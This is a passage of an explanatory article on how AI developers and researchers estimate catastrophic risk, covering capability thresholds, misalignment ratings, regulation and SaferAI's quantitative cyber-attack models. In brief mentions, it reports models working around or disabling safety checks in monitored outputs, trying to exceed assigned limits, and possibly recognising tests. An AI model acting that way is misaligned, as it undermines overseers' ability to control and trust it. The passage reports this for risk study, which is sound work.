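Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20. By the same reasoning as for the site with no recorded attacks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the testers got the model's best performance. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that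 some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

Acting on a small $p$ also has a downside, because $c$ isn't zero for a biologist whose legitimate question gets blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The blocks still covered work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

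Anthropic faced the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the company had gone ahead based on a survey of its own employees. Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because the company does some of the required work without having to settle whether the model is above the threshold.

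### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic bases the CB-2 conclusion mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier assessment. According to the company, these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts.

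Anthropic had earlier concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It had tested the model with people and with automated tasks, including designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still carry genetic material.

Anthropic and OpenAI applied different rules to uncertain evidence. OpenAI treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out, while Anthropic treated CB-2 as not crossed because that was its best judgement. If both companies thought there was a 20% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI would probably treat it as crossed under its rule and Anthropic would not. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its strongest public models.

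Reasoning by comparison avoids repeating months of work, and OpenAI uses it too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computing power at the time of use. The method is less reliable across a series of different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relied on that model being no more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, and the card for Opus 5 compared it with Fable 5. The difference between one model and the next may be small, but these differences can add up, and any mistake in the first full assessment carries over to every model whose assessment relies on it.

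For AI research, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that outside testing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gave consistent results. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks. It didn't set out to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR's work is therefore useful evidence about the model's research ability, but it isn't an audit of the threshold decision.

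### The evidence behind a "low" rating

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. No attacker is involved, so the company can't describe this risk by saying whom the model would help. It uses adjectives for the overall level of risk:

| 2026 | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible (sabotage) |
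| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The first rating comes from Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the second from a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, and the July rating from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. The June card at first gave the rating as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. If the two ratings had been percentages, such as 1% and 0.01%, a reader would have known how much the mistake mattered.

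Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in September, saying it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It deserves credit for raising the rating when the evidence got worse. But Anthropic has not published a probability for either rating, and it released both September models under the higher one. A reader can't tell how much further the rating would have to rise before Anthropic held a model back.

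The full argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It breaks the risk into claims, which is what Kaplan and Garrick would have wanted, but states the main claims in words. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The most that this route could add to the risk is then

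$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.02,$$

or one in 50. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the result is one in 2,500. Both readings fit the words, and many people who would accept the second risk would refuse the first.

Anthropic supports its rating of "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is reasonable as long as one can fail without the others failing. Two of the arguments, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of current ones, probably both depend in part on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both arguments at once.

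Some of the underlying evidence consists of measured rates. Internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety checks or switching them off for its helpers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no long-running deception. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in one evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. These figures help to compare models, but they don't convert into a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how often minor rule-breaking goes with the dangerous kind. The rating stayed at "low" even though the rate in that evaluation had fallen by about 85%.

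*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence". Its author doubts that the behavioural tests measure alignment, and notes that the AI models judging the results are very similar to the model being tested, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about capabilities in *Claude Opus 5*. He says that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work are saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart, so the decision rests on general impressions.

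### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Other industries set risk thresholds, which are limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

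Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what people care about. A company that has committed to a risk threshold in advance will find it harder to justify to itself accepting more risk when a launch is near. It can also compare different dangers on one scale, spend its safety budget accordingly, and avoid committing to particular safeguards too early.

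Applying a risk limit requires estimating the risk, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable. A strict limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Whoever chooses the limit must decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of a general-purpose technology, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right to make that decision than companies.

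They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company picks an acceptable level of risk, models how a capability could lead to harm, and works out which capability would raise the risk above that level. It then tests for that capability.

The capability threshold and the safeguards have to be set together. As an invented example, suppose society will accept an extra one in 1,000 chance per year of a particular attack because of a model, and five groups attempt the attack each year. The model can then add at most about one in 5,000 to each group's chance of success. If safeguards keep the model from helping 19 out of 20 groups, it can add 20 times as much, or one in 250, to the chances of a group that gets through. If 50 groups try instead of five, both limits fall by a factor of ten.

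This procedure still requires a guess about the number of attempts, but the guess is made earlier, so people can examine and dispute it before a launch depends on it. No test could directly detect a one in 5,000 change in a terrorist group's chance of success, so the company would still have to judge which test results correspond to it. Several research groups now build numerical models of this kind. Koessler and colleagues accept these limits and want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until the estimates improve.

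### How outsiders have judged the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

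Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Some measured their risk relative to competitors', which could lower standards across the industry.

The percentages should be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their benchmark from an earlier proposal by one of the team. They graded companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice, and did so before Anthropic's rewrite. A company that deliberately relies on capabilities also loses marks for not defining risk as probability and severity. But the criticism doesn't depend on the grades. If a company doesn't state how much risk it will accept, its choice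 of safeguards still implies a level, as the Norwegian agency's decision about bollards did, and outsiders can't examine that level.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, makes a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). We think the criticism is strongest when applied to the frameworks' reliance on three things all going right: the developer must have thought of the scenario, the tests must catch the ability in time, and the safeguards must hold. If each has an independent 90% chance, all three go right only 73% of the time, which would be poor protection against a possible catastrophe.

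We made up the 90% figure, and the charge of unreasonable confidence fits some companies' statements better than others. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations can't find every potential failure before release, and it raised its misalignment rating partly because it had become less certain. It still released the models, so critics can object that it admitted its uncertainty without acting on it.

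Developers have a practical case for relying on capabilities. They can test a model before release, when they can still hold it back or add safeguards, but they can't control how many people are planning an attack and mostly don't know the number. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, points to "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. Reliable attack rates would be available only after attacks had occurred. This is a good argument for testing capabilities first, but a weaker one for leaving the accepted level of risk unstated, since a company can state a limit even if it can't yet measure its risk precisely.

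### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. Koessler and colleagues consider training computation a very rough proxy for risk, useful mainly for identifying models that need a closer look.

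Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which developers can express in any suitable form, such as a risk score, risk matrix or probability distribution. The estimates can be in words or numbers, so a rating such as "moderate" can be enough, even though the Act's definition of risk refers to probability.

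The code also requires developers to sort risk into measurable tiers defined at least partly by capabilities. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, except that the code doesn't set a level of risk from which to derive the tiers.

Developers must then add a safety margin to allow for what they may have got wrong. The tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, users may find ways to improve it after release, and the safeguards may work less well than expected. For example, Anthropic says it temporarily set Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards to block more than strictly necessary, in case users find ways around them.

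A margin on capabilities is harder to calculate. An engineer can make a beam twice as strong as the expected load requires because she can measure strength and load in the same units, but a developer that wants to stay "well below CB-2" has no agreed unit for the distance. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to keep a gap between the models it had tested and larger ones that might be dangerous. A year later, the company reported that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

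California's SB 53 gives the companies' own wording more weight, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that fears a fine has a reason to avoid numbers in its framework, since vague promises are harder to break. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for the Californian and European rules that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

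## Rebuilding probabilities for AI-enabled attacks from scenarios and expert judgement

Frontier AI developers measure what a model can do, but mostly don't estimate how many people would misuse it or how much damage they would cause. Some researchers are trying to estimate both. Nobody knows how often criminals will use a new model to break into companies, but it may be possible to estimate how many gangs there are, how often they attack and how often each stage of an attack succeeds. Multiplying these estimates gives an expected loss for attacks that haven't happened yet.

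Companies already do this for ordinary cyber attacks with Open FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a standard from The Open Group, an industry consortium. Its three main factors are how often someone attacks, the probability that an attack causes a loss (which Open FAIR calls vulnerability) and the size of the loss. DHS multiplied much the same factors, but Open FAIR keeps them in real units, and analysts give each one a range instead of a single figure. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, which shows how widely the loss could vary.

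In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call FAIR the most mature attempt to apply insurers' methods to cyber risk. But they note that its designers had human attackers in mind, whose abilities change slowly. Analysts using it can't easily trace how a particular AI ability helps with a particular attack.

### An attack in three steps

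Suppose 20 criminal groups each try to hold five companies to ransom every year. To succeed, a group has to get into the company's network, take control of its main computers and encrypt its files before anyone notices. These steps work 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is

$$20 \times 5 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5) \times \$1\text{ million} = \$10\text{ million per year.}$$

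Now suppose an AI system saves each group enough time for 7.5 attempts a year, and raises the chances of the first two steps to 60% and 50%:

$$20 \times 7.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) \times \$1\text{ million} = \$22.5\text{ million per year.}$$

The loss has more than doubled because the number of attempts and the success rate per attempt each rose by 50%. Removing just one of these increases would bring the loss down to $15 million.

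The inputs are guesses, though. If each of the three baseline probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the chance of a successful attack could be anywhere from 3% to 34%, a range spanning a factor of about 11 ($1.5^6$). If the three errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and a simulation that treats each step's range as a 90% range would give a 90% range spanning a factor of about four. But if one mistake lies behind all three errors, such as overrating the gangs' skill, the factor of 11 is the better guide.

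A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents half of the extra $12.5 million in losses looks worth buying, since it saves $6.25 million. But it would save less than $2 million at the bottom of the wider range and about $21 million at the top. The ratio of the loss with the AI system to the loss without it is more reliable than either total, because the loss rises by a factor of 2.25 whichever baseline is right, as long as the AI system improves the steps by the same proportions.

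### The SaferAI method

SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers graded the safety frameworks, published a more elaborate version of this calculation in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages.

The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios for cyber attacks and keep nine. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They break the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types, such as getting in or moving to other machines. They multiply the probabilities of the steps an attack needs. Where either of two methods would do, they calculate the chance that at least one works, as engineers do for the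 sensors at a nuclear site.

The third stage is to set baselines for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. These draw on case studies and on figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. A specialist reviews each baseline.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as evidence of what AI systems can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. The researchers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each of these, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably do, and to estimate how often a given step of the attack would then succeed or how many people would attempt the attack.

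Collecting probability judgements by a fixed procedure like this is called expert elicitation. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her percentage confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. The experts answer alone, discuss their differences, and then answer alone again, without having to agree. The discussion lets them share evidence, and the private second round makes it easier to disagree with a persuasive colleague.

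In the last stage, a simulation runs many rounds. In each round, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the yearly loss. Taking every value in a round from the same expert preserves any consistent optimism or pessimism in that person's answers.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the most capable states). The table shows how the estimated yearly loss changed when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025.

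| Attacker | Scenario | Who estimated AI's effect | Loss compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing (deceptive messages) | Language model | Higher, with the largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Language model | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Language model | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Language model | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware, small company | Nine human experts and a language model | Higher |
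| 3 | Ransomware, large company | Language model | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage, small infrastructure site | Language model | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage, large infrastructure site | Language model | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Language model | Lower |

Losses were much higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. AI raised both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and no single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. There was no clear sign in the models that AI would let ransomware gangs move up from small companies to large ones.

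Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the small-company ransomware model shows why. The human experts expected a much larger increase than the language model did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. A small chance of very large losses also pulled the humans' average above the middle half of their own distribution.

At least one of the two falls may come partly from the way the language model stated its uncertainty. The simulation estimates the average of a quantity from its lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$ as

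$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100. Its average is about 24. If the language model's estimate is that AI raises the most likely value to 11, with a range of 8 to 14, the average is 11. The most likely value has risen, but the average has fallen by more than half because the estimate no longer has a long upper tail. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in the espionage and large-company ransomware models. The language model's output also included the plausible argument that unreliable AI tools could hinder attackers who were already skilled, so part of the fall may be real.

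The rises in seven of the nine scenarios don't mean that AI helps with most kinds of attack, because SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably. SaferAI also assumed that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

### Three false estimates among twelve

SaferAI ran a small test of its review stage. It took a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, replaced three of them with false values, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert to check. The expert challenged all three false values.

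| Step | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high too |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

If he had picked three of the twelve values at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of picking these three. But SaferAI had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Its account gives only his comments on those three, so we can't tell whether he also objected to some of the genuine ones.

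The result supports checking estimates step by step. The three original values multiply to 32% and the false ones to 19%. The errors partly cancel, so a reviewer who saw only the product could easily have missed them. The test shows that one expert could spot large changes to his colleagues' estimates, but he and they could still share mistaken beliefs about ransomware. In its notes on all three original estimates, SaferAI warns that the source material is weak.

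### Weighting experts by test questions

The nine human experts varied considerably in how they handled uncertainty. Ideally, experts whose answers were further from the group's would give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The simulation still gave each expert equal weight.

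The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The method then scores them on calibration (how well their stated confidence matches their results) and on how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off.

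Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each give ranges for 20 questions. The truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges about twice, once on each side. Anna's results match this exactly, so her calibration score is 1. Ben's ranges are half as wide, but the truth falls outside them ten times, five on each side. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only about once in 7,000 tries, so his score is about 0.00014. The credit he gets for narrower ranges is too small to offset this, so Anna's answers determine the combined result.

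Cooke's method stops overconfident experts from benefiting from narrow ranges, which can look like expertise. But the test questions have to resemble the real one. An organiser can ask how many ransomware attacks the police recorded last year, but there is no data yet on how many there would be if every gang had an AI system that could solve all of BountyBench.

### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

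In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, used expert judgement on an event with even less history. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records as general forecasters. (Large language models are the type of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked them how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took various precautions.

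According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% assuming AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A government could compare that with the cost of a precaution.

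The experts gave their overall judgement directly instead of building it up from steps, as in SaferAI's models. This avoids multiplying the errors from each step, but makes it harder to see why two experts disagree. Nobody can check an epidemic forecast soon, because even ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected related forecasts that they could check within months. They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025.

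| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to roughly double the success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have underestimated how much of their skill a beginner lacks. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and that this is only one result.

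The trial doesn't settle how much AI helps, either. The percentages fit five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, our rough calculation is that AI could have cut the success rate to about a fifth of its level without AI, or nearly tripled it. The results do rule out a success rate near 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to the stronger ones released since.

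Learning the result changed forecasters' views of the larger risk only a little. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The study counted outbreaks, including accidental ones, that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. If a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Even a large gain in laboratory skill would therefore raise the forecast to only about double the first estimate, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

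The study also gives some indication of how much Cooke's weighting might achieve here. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they saw the results, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This difference is small beside the spread of opinion. The middle half of all 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The best 15 also disagreed widely about the risk, with the middle half of their answers spanning a factor of more than 70.

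### When one step depends on another

As with threat and vulnerability in the DHS formula, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the steps of an attack are related. Suppose that half of our 20 ransomware groups are skilled and succeed at the three steps 80%, 70% and 80% of the time, while the other half manage 20%, 10% and 20%. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. But the true success rate is

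$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{2} \approx 0.23.$$

The expected loss without AI is therefore about $23 million instead of $10 million, a bigger change than the one we attributed to AI.

SaferAI deals with this by asking experts how likely an attacker is to complete each step, assuming it has completed the one before. In our example, 80% of the groups that get into a network are skilled, so the right answer for the second step is 58%, not 40%. The right answer for the third is 78%. Multiplying 50%, 58% and 78% gives the true rate. But experts have to make this adjustment in their heads, and may give the average for all groups instead.

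The simulation also doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although a higher chance should attract more criminals. If AI's help drew ten more groups into our example, the loss would be $33.75 million instead of $22.5 million.

A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. We could add a "skill" box with arrows to all three steps. Evidence then changes the estimates throughout the diagram. For example, learning that a group has got into a network raises the probability that it is skilled from 50% to 80%, which also makes the remaining steps more likely to succeed.

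SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, in which each step depends only on the previous one and on the AI system's benchmark score. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and four others proposed a more ambitious use of Bayesian networks. Their networks would include defences as well as attackers, and would estimate whether a threat had crossed a limit on acceptable risk. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

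The workshop paper compares the two approaches. SaferAI's scenarios follow an attack closely enough to show which step a defender should make harder. The larger networks are better for deciding whether the overall threat is too high, but they need far more numbers. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the analyst simplifies the probability table. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

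Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, while ten quantities form 45. If experts have to guess the strength of each relationship, adding these connections may introduce more error than it removes. For our example, we would add the skill box, which corrects a large error with a few extra numbers, and leave out most of the rest.

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models of each risk. Two models might give different estimates of the total loss but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. A decision-maker could act on that shared result, but we would give it much less weight if both models relied on the same experts and benchmarks.

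### Attacks that nobody listed

A set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. SaferAI favoured kinds of attack that have happened before, and says this could leave out new combinations, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars. For simplicity, it also assumes that no attack within a scenario succeeds by an unmodelled route. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would account for such routes. If they gave our ransomware groups an independent 5% chance of success, the groups' overall chance would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

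For this reason, several people at the workshop thought that such models give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound is enough to justify a safeguard if the harm it prevents from the listed attacks already exceeds its cost, but it can't show that a model is safe to release. The estimate for a single scenario may not be a lower bound, however, because SaferAI assumes that no safeguards work and no defenders respond.

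In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider missing scenarios the central limitation of current risk analysis for frontier AI. They propose splitting the work between two groups. One group invents possible catastrophes and describes them in detail, including what causes each one and what might stop it. The other group works like an insurance underwriter and estimates each catastrophe's probability and damage. The groups can repeat the process, and *Dark Speculation* recommends examining several kinds of risk in parallel.

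They argue from a mathematical model that the group writing scenarios and the group estimating their probabilities should stay independent. There are also practical reasons to separate them. People who have spent a week on a vivid scenario may come to think it likely, and people who know they will have to defend a probability may drop strange ideas too early. The Norwegian group that dismissed a missile strike as far-fetched was doing both jobs.

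The proposal would probably add scenarios to the list, but nobody can count the ones still missing. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove this kind of uncertainty. The proposal also leaves underwriters with the hardest task, estimating probabilities, because a detailed scenario for an unprecedented event provides no data on how often such events occur.

### Language models in place of experts

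Few people know enough about both AI and cyber attacks to answer SaferAI's questions. The organisation approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The ransomware model alone had ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates and then revise them. A single model can take a month of part-time work. Workshop participants considered superforecasters as a partial substitute. Superforecasters' results in the laboratory trial are encouraging, but it isn't clear that they could judge a technical step in a cyber attack.

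For eight of the nine models, SaferAI took its estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which simulated five invented experts. A human specialist checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, for which human experts also gave estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts disagreed with each other most about these quantities, so it isn't clear whose estimates were more accurate.

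The five characters' estimates are also not independent, because one language model played them all. They agreed with each other more than the humans did and gave narrower ranges, although SaferAI's published instructions include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past. Their estimates of the extra risk were sometimes lower for an AI system that could do a harder task than for one that could do only easier tasks. This should not happen, because under the instructions the stronger system can do the easier tasks too. It may mean SaferAI ranked some tasks wrongly.

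In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is circular, because it may share the blind spots of the systems it is judging. As models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI, their answers might also become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't rule out using models for these estimates, but they call for much more testing and for human oversight.

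We think language models can reasonably produce first drafts of models like these, and human experts could then correct the doubtful numbers that most affect the result. The language models' estimates are a poor basis for claiming that a risk is acceptably low, because their estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts' and their ranges were narrower.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

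Murray and colleagues' best argument for using numbers is that numerical predictions can be proven wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses don't change, something in the model needs fixing. Almost no outcome would disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage.

One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI systems can do every task in BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that combine encrypting files with threatening to publish them. The increase should be large enough for companies that track criminals to notice. But the prediction will be hard to test conclusively, because AI systems, defences and criminals' habits are all changing at once. For example, at least one well-known gang has already moved from this kind of attack to stealing data without encrypting it.

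Trials like the one with novices are easier to interpret, and SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before similar trials in cybersecurity. Those trials could measure how much AI helps with particular steps, but not the number of attackers, which depends on criminals' decisions outside the laboratory.

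## What a single score hides and how uncertainty can be shown

SaferAI's models give a range for each estimate, so a reader can see how unsure the experts were. Most of the other methods produce a single score or label, and the reader has to find out how it was reached.

### Where each method puts likelihood

| Method | What it measures | Where someone judges likelihood | Does it report uncertainty? |
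|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's three-factor model | Value, threat and vulnerability, in words | In the choice of scenarios, and sometimes in the threat rating | No |
| Attack potential | Effort an attack needs | Nowhere, unless users read feasibility as likelihood | No |
| CVSS and EPSS | Severity of a software flaw (CVSS), chance of exploitation within 30 days (EPSS) | CVSS leaves it to the user, EPSS calculates it | CVSS no, EPSS gives a probability without a range |
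| FDA's approach to medical devices | Exploitability and harm to patients | In the advice on how soon to act | No |
| DHS grant formula | Threat, vulnerability and consequence | In the threat tiers | No |
| Nuclear security | Chance that defences stop an assumed attack | In the choice of attackers | Not in the formula |
| AI capability thresholds | What a model can do | In the choice of scenarios, and in phrases such as "cannot rule out" | In words |
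| Rebuilt probabilities for AI-enabled attacks | Attempts, success and damage | In each estimate | Yes, as ranges |

In most of these methods, someone still judges likelihood before the scoring starts or after it ends, so people who see only the score won't notice. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, make a similar objection to AI developers stopping at a capability score, which is only an input to a risk model. Sheikhi listed the Norwegian standard's presentation of results among its four main weaknesses, and wanted the presentation to highlight uncertainty.

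### Spread, weak evidence and disagreement

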